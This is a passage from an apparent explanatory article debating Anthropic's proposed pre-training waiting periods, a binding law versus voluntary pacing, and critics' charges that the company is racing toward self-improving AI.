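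The second complaint is weaker against a waiting period than against audits, because a wait would hurt the company with the newest model the most. But incumbents could still shape the tests, and Mowshowitz worries that companies could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without taking it seriously. He cites the framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with California's SB 53, which is separate from its own scaling policy.

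Voluntary pacing cannot slow a company that declines to join. Google released new models throughout the autumn, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Amodei argues for a binding law on the grounds that one company that refuses to take precautions can endanger everyone.

### Is Anthropic racing anyway?

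The Future of Life Institute objects that Anthropic is itself pursuing the self-improvement it warns about. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He rejects a halt because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed it could be built safely.

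Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build frontier AI safely, or of how Amodei would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition to a pause depends on China.

Anthropic has postponed a training run and asked for a law that would bind it more tightly than its own policy does, so the charge that it is racing regardless of the danger goes too far. The 14-day wait is much weaker evidence of restraint. Häggström supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach a decisive level, in which case the waits would total at most 84 days. Anthropic could adopt the 60-day minimum now. If a new model makes research 25 percent faster, the longer wait would set its research back by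 about another nine days per generation.
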